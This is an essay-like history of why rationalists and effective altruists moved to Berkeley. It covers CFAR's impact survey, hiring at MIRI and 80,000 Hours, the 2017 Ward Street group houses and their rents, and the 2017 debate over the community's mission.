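CFAR's staff also did the coding, and they knew many of the alumni and needed good results to show their funder. That does not mean they cheated, but calling work "high-impact" was a judgment, and people in Berkeley were making it about work that was often done in Berkeley. Keys acknowledged that CFAR might underestimate alumni whose worldview differed from its own.

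The survey is decent evidence that CFAR caused dozens of people to move, but weak evidence that moving increased their impact, because CFAR could not know what similar people would have done if they had stayed at home.

In July 2017 CFAR approached 29 of its highest-impact alumni for interviews and asked what they would have been doing if they had never come across CFAR. It hoped this wording would reduce flattery, because the agreeable answer was that they would have done valuable things anyway. CFAR dropped five people whose paths it did not seem to have affected much, and two more did not reply or did not want a profile. It judged that 13 of the remaining 22 had an increase in impact worth at least as much as a new hire at an effective altruist organization. All 12 who worked directly on AI safety had known about the subject before they came to CFAR, and for eight it was already a major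 focus. Most of the 22 had also struck the staff as especially promising when they arrived. Keys noted that the method would tend to miss anyone who had given up more useful work because of CFAR.

Readers also questioned the measure. One commenter on CFAR's retrospective complained that its list of limitations left out the unreliability of self-reports. A LessWrong writer objected in *No standard metric for CFAR workshops?* that alumni had to reconstruct from memory how a workshop had changed them, and that nobody could compare an IEI with the results of other programs. The writer suggested standard tests of personality and reasoning. Keys replied that CFAR's 2015 study had used some standard measures and had found that participants became more conscientious and less neurotic. A commenter considered these changes small, at about 0.24 and 0.17 of a standard deviation. Keys said that CFAR still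 collected such data but had left it out of the impact report because it was less informative about what alumni did for the world. This was a reasonable answer about personality tests, but the IEI still depended on memory.

### The programs that scored highest

The finding that mattered most to CFAR's plans was that its AI programs had about 3.3 times as much impact per participant, on the weighted scale, as its standard workshops. CFAR could not tell which program had caused a given person's success, so it calculated the ratio in two ways and averaged the results. Giving full credit to every program a person had attended produced 3.7, and crediting only the first produced 2.9.

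Selection probably also explains part of this. People who went to a summer program for AI safety researchers usually already wanted to do AI safety research. The special programs were also mostly free, so CFAR could choose participants regardless of whether they could pay.

In the appeal to donors that accompanied the report, CFAR's executive director, Pete Michaud, assumed that running more such programs would reproduce the 3.3. He proposed raising the share of special programs from about 20 percent to 89 percent and increasing the number of participants by a third, and predicted that impact would rise by 275 percent. But the multiplication gives 2.75 times the previous impact, a rise of 175 percent. Michaud considered whether the best candidates would run out, and suggested that skeptics multiply the estimate by 0.8. He did not adjust for the possibility that the earlier participants would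 have done well without the programs.

Open Philanthropy gave CFAR another $1,000,000 in January 2018. It planned to judge this grant mainly on whether CFAR provided adequate evidence that its programs improved people's careers (Open Philanthropy, *Center for Applied Rationality*, 2018). In 2020 Open Philanthropy made a final "exit grant" of $375,000, enough for about a year. CFAR (2025) said it had gone "pretty quiet" from 2020 until mid-2025.

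## Hiring at MIRI and the relocation of 80,000 Hours

A CFAR alumnus who wanted to do AI safety research could apply to MIRI, but MIRI had very few jobs. In the summer of 2015 it had three research fellows and was taking on three more researchers, according to MIRI's *Final fundraiser day* (2015). In the autumn of 2016 MIRI told supporters that it was "still fairly funding-constrained" and that donations over the winter would have an especially large effect on its hiring plans.

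MIRI brought people to Berkeley one at a time by offering them jobs. The careers group 80,000 Hours instead moved its existing staff from Britain to the Bay Area, and returned less than three years later.

### MIRI's money and its shortage of people

MIRI's money problem eased in 2017, when it raised $5,849,500, according to MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018). This was more than two and a half times the 2016 total. About 42 percent of the money raised in 2017 came in cryptocurrency, which had risen sharply in price, and one anonymous donor gave $1.01 million. The 2017 total also included the first $1.25 million of a three-year, $3.75 million grant, which Open Philanthropy announced in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017).

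That December, MIRI (2017) set a goal of hiring around ten research staff over the next two years, mostly software engineers. MIRI (2017) described this in its newsletter as doubling the research team, which implies that the team then had about ten researchers. Five people had joined during 2017, but the researchers working on aligning advanced machine-learning systems had left on good terms, and the team had grown less than planned.

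MIRI thought that $1.25 million from its winter fundraiser would let it hire about twice as fast, provided that hiring went better than expected. The fundraiser brought in $2,504,625 (MIRI, 2017). But by late November 2018, almost a year later, MIRI had added only three researchers (MIRI, 2018). Its spending had risen from $2.1 million to about $3.5 million, partly because it used the extra money to search more widely for recruits. This is fairly good evidence that suitable people had become scarcer than money, though MIRI still called funding "something of a bottleneck", if less of one than before.

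The search eventually succeeded. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019), published that May, forecast six to eight hires by the end of the year. In December, MIRI (2019) reported that the team had grown by eight in two years and that a ninth person would start in February.

MIRI probably had about 13 researchers at the end of 2018. It also named five operations staff in an update that September, which suggests a total of perhaps 20 people. Not all of its recruits had to move. Jesse Liptrap had worked at UC Berkeley, and others came from Bay Area companies such as PayPal and the self-driving car firm Cruise. MIRI's vacancies can therefore explain only a small part of the migration, and the hope of getting a job there may have mattered more. Most applicants to the AI Summer Fellows Program could not expect a job at MIRI, but according to MIRI (2018), over 170 people applied for its 30 places in 2018,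 up from 50 applicants for 20 places the year before.

### Whom MIRI wanted, and where

MIRI's older, mathematical research gave little feedback on whether it was heading in the right direction, so MIRI required new researchers to have very similar instincts about which problems were worth pursuing. The projects it began in 2017 involved more programming, which gives clearer feedback because a program either runs or doesn't. MIRI therefore felt it could relax this requirement somewhat and hire more engineers.

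In its *2018 update* (2018), MIRI asked for people who "natively think in math or code", took the problem seriously and were about as capable as a very good Google programmer. They did not need a doctorate, a background in machine learning or research experience. A year earlier, its two main requirements for engineers had been programming ability and "value alignment", which here presumably meant sharing MIRI's goals. MIRI was willing to pay strong research applicants whatever salary they needed.

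Anyone joining the projects that MIRI found most exciting had to be in Berkeley, and MIRI offered help with relocating. It made exceptions for other kinds of work. Jimmy Rintjema, who ran its digital infrastructure, lived in Canada and was officially a contractor, though MIRI thought of him as full-time staff.

Secrecy probably explains much of the rule for researchers. From early 2017 MIRI increasingly kept its results to itself, and by late 2018 most stayed internal unless someone decided to release them. Its two main reasons were that an insight into making AI safe might also help somebody make AI more powerful, and that researchers thought more freely when they knew nobody outside would hear their half-formed ideas. MIRI expected the policy to make it harder to evaluate new researchers and to get useful criticism from scholars elsewhere.

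This weakens the argument that people should move to Berkeley because people there knew things they had not written down. A MIRI researcher might hear about unpublished work, but a programmer who had moved nearby was not supposed to. MIRI even observed that early scientific work has often come from people who were solitary or geographically isolated. It wanted its own researchers close together but did not need hundreds of other rationalists nearby.

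MIRI's pitch to candidates in 2018 was mainly about the work. MIRI listed six things it could offer, including a chance to improve humanity's odds of survival and a serious research atmosphere. None of the six was about Berkeley or the rationalists who lived there. MIRI did praise its staff as unusually caring, creative and persistent, and it warned that it would be "a pretty terrible deal if all you wanted was a job".

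Elsewhere in the same post, MIRI wrote that many people at first found its outlook weird or wrong, and that some came round after months or years of contact with it. It suggested that readers who thought they might do the same start with Yudkowsky's writings, a CFAR workshop or "just hanging out with folks in or near MIRI", the last of which was much easier for people living in Berkeley.

### 80,000 Hours comes to California

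80,000 Hours, legally part of the Centre for Effective Altruism, advised graduates in their twenties on how to do more good with their careers. It first tried working from the Bay Area from June to September 2015, when it took part in Y Combinator, a program that trains and funds startups. Its costs rose by 60 percent that year, to about £182,000, mainly because of this stay.

In May 2016 the trustees approved a longer move. 80,000 Hours (2016) expected the Bay Area's "talent pool and ecosystem" to help it grow quickly in the long run. It also called the region the most active hub for effective altruism, and it had contacts among startups there through Y Combinator. Individuals gave one another different reasons for moving, such as friendship or a better chance of being hired.

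Benjamin Todd, who ran the group, told supporters that month that it planned to be in the Bay Area by August and "fully moved by Oct", with visas as the next step. October was only the planned date, though LessWrong gives it as the date the group completed the move. 80,000 Hours' *Annual review December 2017* (2017) reports that everyone on the team had a visa by April 2017, eleven months after the trustees' decision.

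During 2016 some of the staff at 80,000 Hours worked in separate places. In its review that December, 80,000 Hours (2016) admitted to switching priorities too often and thought that working in different offices had made some of this worse. Jesse Avshalomov, the new head of growth, had taken longer than expected to settle in, partly because he worked remotely. Its remedy was to put all the full-time staff in one Bay Area office, which was reasonable, though the slow move had probably caused some of the separation.

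The move itself increased costs by about 25 percent, according to the same review. The basic budget for 2017 was about £585,000, so a similar team would have cost about £468,000 without the move. The difference of £117,000 a year was roughly the cost of employing two more junior people.

### Did moving help it hire?

80,000 Hours added three full-time staff in 2017, but none of them seems to have come from the Bay Area's talent pool. Brenton Mayer, a doctor from Australia, had accepted an offer before the year began. Peter Hartree had been the group's engineer in 2015 and was still doing freelance work for it. Niel Bowerman had been on the team in 2013 and then worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Avshalomov came from a Bay Area startup, but he joined in the summer of 2016, before the team had finished moving, and left in 2017 because the role did not suit him. One year of hiring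 is limited evidence, and the group also held trials with three other strong candidates, but effective altruists in other countries already knew most of the people it hired.

80,000 Hours' hiring was limited more by its capacity to manage staff than by a shortage of candidates. In December 2016, Todd could not easily manage more people, and the group planned to hire no one for about six months. A year later, it had plenty of money, half of it from Open Philanthropy, and said its team's capacity was the more urgent limit. Todd was again close to the number of people he could manage, so other staff began learning to manage. Being near more candidates would therefore have done little for 80,000 Hours, while MIRI had more to gain because it had work for more researchers than it could find.

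80,000 Hours appointed five team leads in 2018 and grew to the equivalent of 12.6 full-time staff. That December, it listed relocating to London among its priorities for the next year, and it moved back to Britain in 2019. The list gave no reason for the move. Cost, visas and old ties to Britain are plausible reasons, but these are guesses, and the return doesn't show what the organisation thought of Berkeley.

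The case of 80,000 Hours shows that a move like this can be reversed. The group planned to leave about twenty months after the last visas came through. Much of its work was online, and its advisers spoke to people over Skype, so it could serve the same readers from London. Staff could also keep working with most of their colleagues by moving together. But the group had paid to set up an office in California and then needed another in London.

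An individual who moved to join MIRI was in a weaker position. If the job went badly, going home meant leaving the job, the colleagues and any new friends at once. A foreigner might not even have time to choose, because American work visas usually depend on the employer that sponsored them. (MIRI itself thought about leaving Berkeley in 2021.)

### Hiring people you already know

MIRI had good reasons to recruit people it already knew, since research ability is hard to judge from an interview and a bad hire does a lot of damage in a team of ten. MIRI said it generally hired its mathematical researchers from people it had met through online forums, visits and programs such as the summer fellowship. To recruit engineers, it ran invitation-only workshops with CFAR. Ben Weinstein-Raun attended one and later joined MIRI. Nick Tarleton, whom MIRI hired in 2017, had attended its first summer fellows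 program.

But candidates could do all of this without living in Berkeley. They could post on LessWrong from anywhere, join a local group that studied MIRI's research, or fly in for a four-and-a-half-day workshop. Michael Page, a lawyer in Washington, DC, had few social ties to effective altruists when he read an 80,000 Hours article on the shortage of people for such work. The article prompted him to leave law sooner than he otherwise would have, and he became a senior manager at the Centre for Effective Altruism. Cases like his weaken the argument for moving first and looking for a job afterwards.

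Living far from a hub did have drawbacks for some people. In 2026, people were again urging effective altruists to move to the Bay Area. In *most EAs should probably not be living in high cost-of-living (HCOL) areas*, matthes (2026) suggested that anyone with a portable job should ask whether their rent was worth paying. A commenter on the essay who had moved home to Melbourne after several years in Oxford and London suspected that the move had greatly reduced the good they could do, even with one or two conferences a year. They thought that living outside a hub did less harm if the person stayed in the same country and time zone as the employers.

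Hiring from one social circle tends to produce a staff who agree with each other. By MIRI's own account, people often took months or years to absorb its outlook. Someone who has spent those years among MIRI's friends will need less persuading and so be easier to hire, but may also be less likely to notice a bad assumption that everyone around them shares. The rationalist writer Sarah Constantin argued that the community's projects should hire people from outside it. MIRI took a small step in that direction when it relaxed its demands on research taste, but it still required value alignment, which limited how far it could go.

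### When colleagues are also friends and housemates

Jessica Taylor, one of the CFAR alumni who joined MIRI, worked there from 2015 to 2017. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, Taylor (2021) recalled choosing MIRI over a better-paid research job at Google because the problem seemed more important and she wanted to work with people who took the Sequences seriously. She met many of her friends through LessWrong and MIRI. Some of her most important friendships, including one with a housemate, grew out of a shared interest in psychological self-improvement, which was also a major focus around MIRI and CFAR. As a result, she had "relatively little work-life separation", which she thought had both upsides and downsides.

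The downsides mattered more once she disagreed with MIRI. She doubted that human-level AI was as close as MIRI's leaders believed, and she disliked the new secrecy, under which researchers were not supposed to ask one another about their work. At an ordinary company she could have complained to friends with no stake in the matter, but many of her friends now belonged to the same circle, and she had drifted away from older friends and family, who did not understand why the work was so important. She feared that people would call her crazy and marginalize her. She later suspected that MIRI would not have hired her if she had been more inclined to trust her own judgment over an organization's.

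This is one person's account, written four years later, and others disputed parts of it. Taylor had a severe mental health crisis in October 2017. She connected her crisis and several others with the environment around MIRI and CFAR, though she acknowledged that not everyone involved had worked for either. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, replied in the comments that most of these people had been involved with a separate group that recruited from the same social network, and he blamed that group instead. He conceded that he lacked hard evidence for some of this.

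The dispute was hard to settle, and the reason matters more for hiring than who was right. As Taylor pointed out, CFAR had no clear boundary, because its events and conversations mixed staff with people who did not work there. When an employer, its alumni and their friends form one social circle, it is hard to say where the employer's responsibility ends. An unhappy employee may also have nobody nearby to talk to who doesn't know the boss.

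Taylor did not regret choosing MIRI over Google or a university, and she thought ordinary companies could be harmful too. She could have found another job in the region, but it would not have given her a second group of friends.

The same overlap appeared in other hubs. Ben Garfinkel, a Yale graduate, met Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours at an event, took an internship in Oxford partly through Wiblin's introductions, and then lived with him while the two discussed at length what Garfinkel should do next. Garfinkel found research he wanted to do, but his housemate was also his career adviser. A contributor to *Say nay to the Bay as the default* later described a clear pyramid of status in the Bay Area, with access to the best workspaces at the top. The contributor found Boston more relaxed, but expected it to develop its own pyramid if it ever became as important a hub.

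Some people enjoyed living this way. AI Impacts, Katja Grace's small research group on the future of AI, worked from a spare room in her house until it moved to the house of a colleague, Tegan. Grace (2018) liked the change because Tegan had a very nice rug and an excellent snack drawer.

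## Shared housing on Ward Street, 2017

On 3 July 2017 Scott Alexander announced on his blog, Slate Star Codex, that he was moving back to California. He had just finished four years of psychiatric training in Michigan and had accepted a job in the San Francisco metropolitan area. In *To The Great City!* (2017) he recalled that on leaving the Bay Area in 2013 he had written himself a letter to open if he ever wanted to stay in Michigan. He never needed to open the letter, which was meant to remind him of his friends out west and of an intellectual climate he compared to Athens in 400 BC and Florence in 1400.

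Alexander was moving for the people there. He told a commenter that he hated San Francisco itself and was trying to stay out of it. He liked his fellow trainees in Michigan, but used two terms from the novelist Kurt Vonnegut to distinguish them from his readers. The trainees were his "granfalloon", a team brought together for some ordinary purpose. The rationalists, effective altruists and others who read him were his "karass", people who belong together however little time they spend in one place.

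Two days later, in an open thread that LessWrong quotes, he wrote that Ward Street was "quickly becoming the center of the rationalist scene in Berkeley". He said he would stay there at first, and that he and others wanted as many people as possible to live near each other. A three-bedroom, one-bathroom house was about to become available for $4,100 a month.

Alexander made the larger offer on 20 July in *Classified Thread 2*. He described a Bay Area scene of "a few hundred interesting people", many of whom lived in group houses because rents were high. Four of these houses had ended up close together on Ward Street, and he and his friends now had first refusal on four more, three next to the existing cluster and one a few blocks away. The four additional houses had 19 or 20 bedrooms in total, so with one person to a room they could hold 6 or 7 percent of a community of 300. Alexander invited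 existing members and any reader who liked the idea to apply.

Applicants were to write to Katja Grace, who published her own invitation, "Be my neighbor", the same day. Two years earlier she had started a house called the Bailey by inviting a list of people she especially wanted to live with. She wrote that there was always someone interesting to talk to, the dog was cute and the house's internal currency was confusing. Ideally, she wanted private homes around a central place where people could go for company, with one person mowing everyone's lawn and one excellent washing machine instead of five bad ones. She saw a rationalist neighborhood as the next step up from a rationalist house. She offered to match people who had no group of their own, and hoped to start showing the houses the following week.

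### What a room cost

Berkeley's Rent Stabilization Board records what new tenants pay. *Market Medians* (Bursell and Fabish, 2020) gives the median rents by quarter and number of bedrooms. The table compares the medians for July to September 2017 with the Ward Street offers. Alexander gave no price for the largest house, which had seven or eight bedrooms and would be available in September.

| Home | Monthly rent | Rent per bedroom |
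|---|---|---|
| Ward Street, three bedrooms (5 July) | $4,100 | $1,367 |
| Ward Street, five bedrooms (20 July) | $5,500 | $1,100 |
| Ward Street, four bedrooms (20 July) | $4,200 | $1,050 |
| A few blocks away, three bedrooms (20 July) | $3,100 | $1,033 |
| Berkeley median, studio | $1,800 | $1,800 |
| Berkeley median, one bedroom | $2,025 | $2,025 |
| Berkeley median, two bedrooms | $2,800 | $1,400 |
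| Berkeley median, three bedrooms | $3,650 | $1,217 |

A room in the five-bedroom house cost $925 a month less than a typical one-bedroom apartment. By the rule of thumb that rent should take no more than 30 percent of income, a person needed to earn about $81,000 a year to rent the apartment and $44,000 to rent the room. A programmer could afford either, but the difference could determine whether an intern or a junior nonprofit employee came at all.

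Most of the saving came from sharing with anyone, rationalist or not. A third of the median three-bedroom rent was $808 less than the rent for living alone, and the cheap house a few blocks from Ward Street saved only another $183. The board published no medians for larger homes, but a third bedroom added $850 to the typical rent. If a fourth and fifth had each added the same amount, rooms would have rented for $1,125 in a four-bedroom house and $1,070 in a five-bedroom one, which is close to what the Ward Street landlord was asking. The house in the open thread cost exactly as much as the median three-bedroom home rented that spring.

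These comparisons are rough because the board's figures leave out homes exempt from registration, which may have included some of these houses, and the three-bedroom median for that summer is based on only 53 new tenancies. Alexander warned that the houses were old and not especially well maintained, though he and his friends thought they were basically solid.

One of his readers calculated that a fifth of $5,500 was a better deal than room and board at the university. Another wrote that they lived somewhere else and paid "a different amount for rent", which a third reader took as a joke about whether it was wise to put the rationalist community in the Bay Area.

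According to Bursell and Fabish, the median rent for a newly let one-bedroom apartment in Berkeley rose 53 percent between 2012 and 2017, from $1,325 to $2,027. Someone who followed friends there five years later therefore faced a much higher rent than they had on arrival.

### Why the same street

The case for putting several group houses on one street, beyond cheap rooms, is that friends can visit for things that wouldn't be worth a longer journey. The writer Alicorn, who had a small child, gave an example in *I Want To Live In A Baugruppe*, a post that Grace's invitation linked to. A parent who wants to go to the bathroom alone, or to eat a meal without a child screaming, can't reasonably ask a friend to drive ten minutes to help, but can ask a friend next door.

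Conversation is also easier between neighbors. Few people will cross the bay to try out a half-formed idea, and a host who has to send invitations will usually wait for an occasion that justifies them. Neighbors meet on the way to the shops. A parent who replied to Alicorn was free at 5:30 in the evening or after 9, when the children were asleep, and loved visitors at 9. That hour suits someone from across the street much better than someone with a train to catch. Sarah Constantin also praised living among friends.

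Each house also made the next one easier to fill, because Grace could advertise the company of the people already on Ward Street, including herself, and of everyone who had agreed to move there. Landlords had reasons to cooperate. One of Alicorn's readers observed that most like to let to the friends of good tenants, who will probably be good tenants too and are less likely to leave if they live near people they know. Rationalists had already taken over one four-unit building, Godric's Hollow, a unit at a time. It helped that the landlord there knew some of them and was a fan of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's long work of fan fiction.

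Alicorn still thought a street was fragile, because no one friendly to the community controlled all the houses and a few ordinary departures could ruin it. Alicorn wanted a *baugruppe*, a German word used here for something between a street of friends and a college dormitory. Ten to twenty adults would live in a building controlled by the community or a sympathetic owner. Dozens of readers said they were interested, including a 19-year-old Canadian who would have moved to the Bay Area just for this and another reader who desperately wanted a *baugruppe* somewhere else.

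One commenter, citing a book about founding ecological villages, warned that most people who express enthusiasm may change their minds when they have to pay. Another, who had long tried to start a shared housing development, thought that building one out of separate houses didn't really work in a major city without tremendous luck. This commenter also believed that American fair housing law would stop a group from reserving separate homes for its own members. Others doubted this because the law bans discrimination only on certain grounds, such as race, and not being a rationalist isn't one of them.

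Ward Street avoided the largest of these problems because nobody had to buy or build anything. Grace needed only enough tenants for a few leases, and she could start within days.

### The group house as a way in

Renting a room in a group house was a fairly small commitment for a newcomer, who needed a deposit and could leave without selling anything. In a later discussion, *Are our community grouphouses typically rented or owned*, someone who had lived in several group houses wrote that most were rented and that many residents stayed only a few months to a year. The same person had once looked into buying a house with a friend but gave up when the friend took a job in another city.

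Short stays meant that rooms opened up often. If the average resident stayed a year, 19 bedrooms would produce a vacancy about every three weeks. Each vacancy would let somebody new move in, but the organizers would have to find 19 people a year to keep the houses full. When tenants share the rent of a whole house, an empty room means the others pay more. With one room empty in the five-bedroom house, the other four people would each owe $1,375 instead of $1,100.

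Alicorn's spouse could pay for their house alone, so the couple could choose roommates for their company or their help with the child, even people with no money. A newcomer without savings might live in Berkeley under such an arrangement, but would need to stay on good terms with the host.

Alexander ended his advertisement with a disclaimer. He had enjoyed living in the Bay Area, but he called its prices terrible and its politics absurd, and thought it was too sparse for people who love big cities and too dense for people who love quiet suburbs. Some people had found the rationalist community there "life-changingly good", while others had found it disappointing and hard to get into. He hoped that living on Ward Street with a few people who had to talk to them would help newcomers get into the community, but he offered "no guarantees".

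In the comments under *To The Great City!*, a reader who had lived in the Bay Area for a couple of years and had no local friends asked where all these interesting people were. The commenter raemon777 answered that the place "you're supposed to move to" was the middle of Berkeley, and apparently Ward Street in particular. raemon777 could count on seeing strangers in CFAR or effective altruism T-shirts there.

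The answer was probably accurate and kindly meant, but it also implied to a lonely person that they had moved to the wrong part of the Bay Area. Nobody in the thread claimed that living farther away made someone less of a rationalist, and one reader said several meetups had been held at their home in San Jose. Still, when much of a community's social life happens in a few neighboring houses, people who live an hour away will miss the unplanned gatherings and may reasonably conclude that they are not part of the inner circle. Even people on Ward Street could recognize a T-shirt without knowing its owner, and many newcomers had trouble making friends after they arrived.

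Living in the center meant a long commute for some people who worked elsewhere. San Francisco was a manageable train ride away, but one of Alexander's readers complained that there was no sane way to get from Berkeley to the jobs in Silicon Valley. A Bay Area resident guessed that the trip from Ward Street to Facebook on the company's bus took about an hour and a half each way.

### One landlord and few vacancies

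One landlord owned all four houses in the July advertisement. Alexander and his friends had found this landlord "pretty reasonable" in the past. Having one friendly owner made it possible to claim four houses at once, but it also meant that 19 or 20 people's homes would depend on the plans of someone outside the community. If the landlord sold the houses or wanted different tenants, the eight-house cluster could lose half its houses, and the rest would be less attractive to the next applicant.

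Replacing the existing tenants would have been hard, because long-term tenants in Berkeley often pay much less than new ones and so have a good reason to stay. At the end of 2017, the median rent was $2,943 for all the three-bedroom units that Bursell and Fabish counted and $3,900 for those rented out that year.

Rationalists found a way to use this gap. *Adversity Creates Community*, a later essay by a writer familiar with Bay Area housing, describes how members who are moving out tell their friends months ahead and pass the lease on, so the house never reaches the open market. The new residents skip a search that can take more than a year, and may keep an old, low rent. The landlord gets tenants whom the previous ones have vouched for. The writer thinks this makes people behave better toward each other, because access to housing depends on good standing.

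A commenter on the essay called the practice a "terrible, invisible form of exploitation", since people outside the circle never get a chance at the house and never find out why. This is a strong objection, and it also applies to newly arrived rationalists, who have no standing yet and have not heard which leases are ending. The 2017 advertisements were more open, because anyone who read a popular blog could answer them.

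### What became of the cluster

It is unclear whether Grace filled the four houses, and no public count of who took them has been found. LessWrong's history of the Bay Area, last edited in September 2020, has only the words "Ward Street stuff" where an account of the street would go. The advertisements are good evidence that four houses already stood close together and that some well-connected people wanted eight, but they don't establish that the street ever had eight.

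By September 2020, most of the rationalist houses mingyuan knew had moved or dissolved. A commenter on *Are our community grouphouses typically rented or owned* assumed, without data, that half of such houses fell apart because of conflict. Someone who knew the Bay Area houses strongly disagreed and could think of only one public story of a house that ended badly. They said many houses closed around the start of the pandemic, often because housemates disagreed about how to respond to it. They also said others broke up amicably because young single people's lives kept changing.

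A few shared houses lasted much longer. *Adversity Creates Community* reports that at least two large Bay Area houses had stayed within the community for over a decade. In each, one person held the lease, lived in the house and sublet the other rooms.

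## The 2017 dispute over what Berkeley was for

Sarah Constantin liked living on a street in Berkeley with her friends as neighbors. On 8 August 2017, nineteen days after Alexander and Grace advertised the Ward Street houses, she published *The Craft is Not The Community*. She thought the Berkeley rationalist community was succeeding as a home for its members but doing badly at projects meant to affect anyone else. Her title refers to *The Craft and the Community*, a 2009 series in which Yudkowsky said he hoped readers would develop the art of reasoning together.

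The argument that followed lasted nearly two years. Most participants accepted much of Constantin's description but disagreed about whether it was bad news, and about whether people should move to Berkeley for each other's company or for the mission.

### A good home

Constantin judged a culture by what it rewards and punishes, not by its slogans. By that standard, she wrote, the core value of rationalist Berkeley was "unconditional tolerance of weirdos". She meant this mostly as praise. Its members had set up several shared houses, had a serious plan for a *baugruppe* and early plans for an alternative to school, and were starting to organize mutual aid and ways to settle disputes. She thought that within ten years they might succeed in building a community that looked after its people.

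She thought outside projects were different from a home because they need standards. The people running them have to turn away incompetent people and expect results from the rest. Tesla and MIT, she pointed out, don't have to take everyone, and they wouldn't work if they did. A home can't work that way, because it exists for the particular people who live there, and nobody can exclude a neighbor's child for lack of talent.

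So Constantin wanted to separate the two. Rationalists had founded successful startups, but almost never by hiring only other rationalists. She worked in drug development, at a company that had no connection to the community and needed good biologists and engineers, whether or not they shared rationalists' sense of humor. AI research likewise needed the strongest computer scientists, and she thought most people in the field knew this. She welcomed friendships between the two worlds. But she thought anyone frustrated that their neighbors didn't share their goal should look for collaborators who did, probably somewhere else, and judge them by their track records.

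Constantin also warned against mistaking a good time for progress. Friends who spend an evening inventing theories of psychology, she argued, have not advanced psychology unless they produce something outsiders can use, even if they have registered as a nonprofit. Like Alexander a month earlier, she brought up ancient Athens, but her point was that most of its roughly 300,000 people did not go down in history, and that any new Athens would involve a lot of farming and weaving.

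Her reasoning about standards is persuasive, but she offered little evidence that outside projects were going badly. She named no failures and didn't compare the community's record with anyone else's. The only measurement she cited was about reasoning ability, and she had to correct it. She first recalled that community members scored no higher than other well-educated people on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short quiz in which the obvious answers are wrong. She then remembered that in the 2012 LessWrong survey, readers had done significantly better on questions about cognitive bias than the participants in the original studies. Neither version is much evidence about Berkeley, because the survey covered the website's readers, many of whom had presumably read about such questions before.

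### The reply from New York

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger in New York, replied the same month in "What Is Rationalist Berkeley's Community Culture?" and followed it on 20 August with "Paths Forward on Berkeley Culture Discussion". He applauded the building of a real community, but thought that if Constantin had described it correctly, it had lost the mission, which was a disaster.

Part of Mowshowitz's explanation was that Berkeley had made the rationalists less ambitious. "The rationalists took on Berkeley, and Berkeley won," he wrote. He drew on Paul Graham, a co-founder of Y Combinator, who had written in 2008 that great cities push their residents toward particular ambitions, such as getting richer in New York. Graham had tried living in Berkeley and found that people there mainly wanted to live better, which he considered civilized but not ambitious.

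An exchange under Constantin's post worried him even more. A commenter called blacktrance described the community as something between a neighborhood, which includes whoever lives there, and a chess club, which can require a certain rating. Blacktrance said its members broadly agreed with the Sequences and tolerated odd people because they took unusual ideas seriously. Constantin answered that this might have been true in about 2012 but no longer was.

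Mowshowitz still wanted the community to be a base for ambitious work, and he wanted it to have standards again. Newcomers would get a year or two to learn the basic thinking skills and develop some liking for the Sequences. He thought everyone should aspire to help save the world, even if not everyone worked on it, and that the people who did should be the most respected. He was happy to welcome outcasts, as long as that did not become the community's purpose. If it was too late to fix Berkeley, he thought the people who still cared about the mission should carry on elsewhere.

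He also responded to Constantin's advice about hiring. Outsiders constantly press an organization to care a little less about accuracy to get more done, and he thought a team that shared rationalist habits could refuse. This is an advantage of hiring from one's own circle, but it has to outweigh the loss of every better-qualified candidate outside it.

The weakness of Mowshowitz's case is that it relied on Constantin's report. He acknowledged that people who lived in the area could judge it better than he could, and he hoped that she was wrong. He also said he still had high hopes for MIRI and CFAR, which is a large exception, since they were a big part of why people associated Berkeley with the mission. A pleasant, unambitious social scene can exist in the same town as a few hard-working research groups, as happens in many university towns. To show that the scene was harming the mission,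 he needed evidence that it had distracted people who would otherwise have done important work, and Constantin had not claimed to have any.

### The buzz

Raymond Arnold, who had recommended Ward Street to a lonely reader under the username raemon777, was driving across the country to move to Berkeley during the dispute. He had heard about the drama, but he wrote that whenever he visited the Bay Area there was "a palpable buzz in the air", a sense that of course saving the world was something a person might do. This feeling had changed his life. He also wanted people who were only making their shared home nicer to be able to say so without sensing disapproval.

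This is probably the best defense of Berkeley from that August. People in most places may find it odd to want to prevent human extinction, and it is hard to keep working on something that all your friends find strange. A community that makes the ambition feel normal can help outside projects without supplying any of their staff. Constantin's sharp division between home and work barely accounts for this kind of help.

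But Arnold had experienced this buzz as a visitor. Evan Gaensbauer (2018), a Vancouver organizer who wrote *The Berkeley Community & The Rest Of Us*, suggested that many rationalists from elsewhere saw Berkeley only during workshops, reunions and conferences, and went home thinking it was always like that. Another commenter on the post said that the thriving community these visitors imagined existed only at CFAR workshops, and that people in Berkeley had the same slump after a workshop as people in Vancouver.

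Ben Hoffman, who wrote as Benquo and already lived in Berkeley, was much harsher. In a comment on Mowshowitz's post, which Gaensbauer preserved, he wrote that he felt he needed to leave even if there was no community for him anywhere else. He took the situation as some evidence that the rationalist project "was never or only very briefly real". In his view, it had been overrun almost immediately by "MOPs", slang for casual members of the public who flock to a subculture once others have made it fun, and it now served largely as a way for people to find mates. He thought that might be all right for an ordinary club but was disappointing in a group that advertised itself as literally trying to save the world and not lying to itself.

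Gaensbauer replied that the community had not declined "immediately". By this account, it began with LessWrong around 2008 or 2009 and had three or four good years. It was still producing things like CFAR in 2012 or 2013, and Constantin herself placed its better days in about 2012. This answers the claim about timing but doesn't rebut the claim that the community declined. Mowshowitz agreed with Hoffman that something was badly wrong, but thought most people should try to fix it before walking away. Hoffman continued to take part in the community.

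Arnold and Hoffman may both have been right about what they had seen, as Alexander's disclaimer in *Classified Thread 2* would suggest.

### Had the mission moved next door?

Gaensbauer also suggested, as nobody else had, that the people who most wanted to save the world might have started calling themselves effective altruists rather than lost interest. That movement seemed to him worse at building friendships but better at making progress on outward goals. A rationalist who noticed this would sensibly spend more time there, and the people left at rationalist events would then look less serious, even if nobody had changed their mind. Mowshowitz called the idea "a reasonable suspect" and thought it was certainly part of the explanation.

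It fits Open Philanthropy's growing role as a funder in Berkeley, and also the complaints in the comments on Gaensbauer's post the following spring, which were nearly the reverse of the earlier ones. One commenter said that a group within Berkeley working on existential risk recruited from the rest of the community and partly weakened it by doing so. Another wanted vastly more resources for existential risk, but complained that some well-meaning people were interested only in work directly about it, which deprived the community of support.

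If these commenters were right, the mission was strong enough in 2018 to compete with the community for its most capable people. That seems inconsistent with the idea that comfortable living had displaced the mission.

### A post-mortem from a distance

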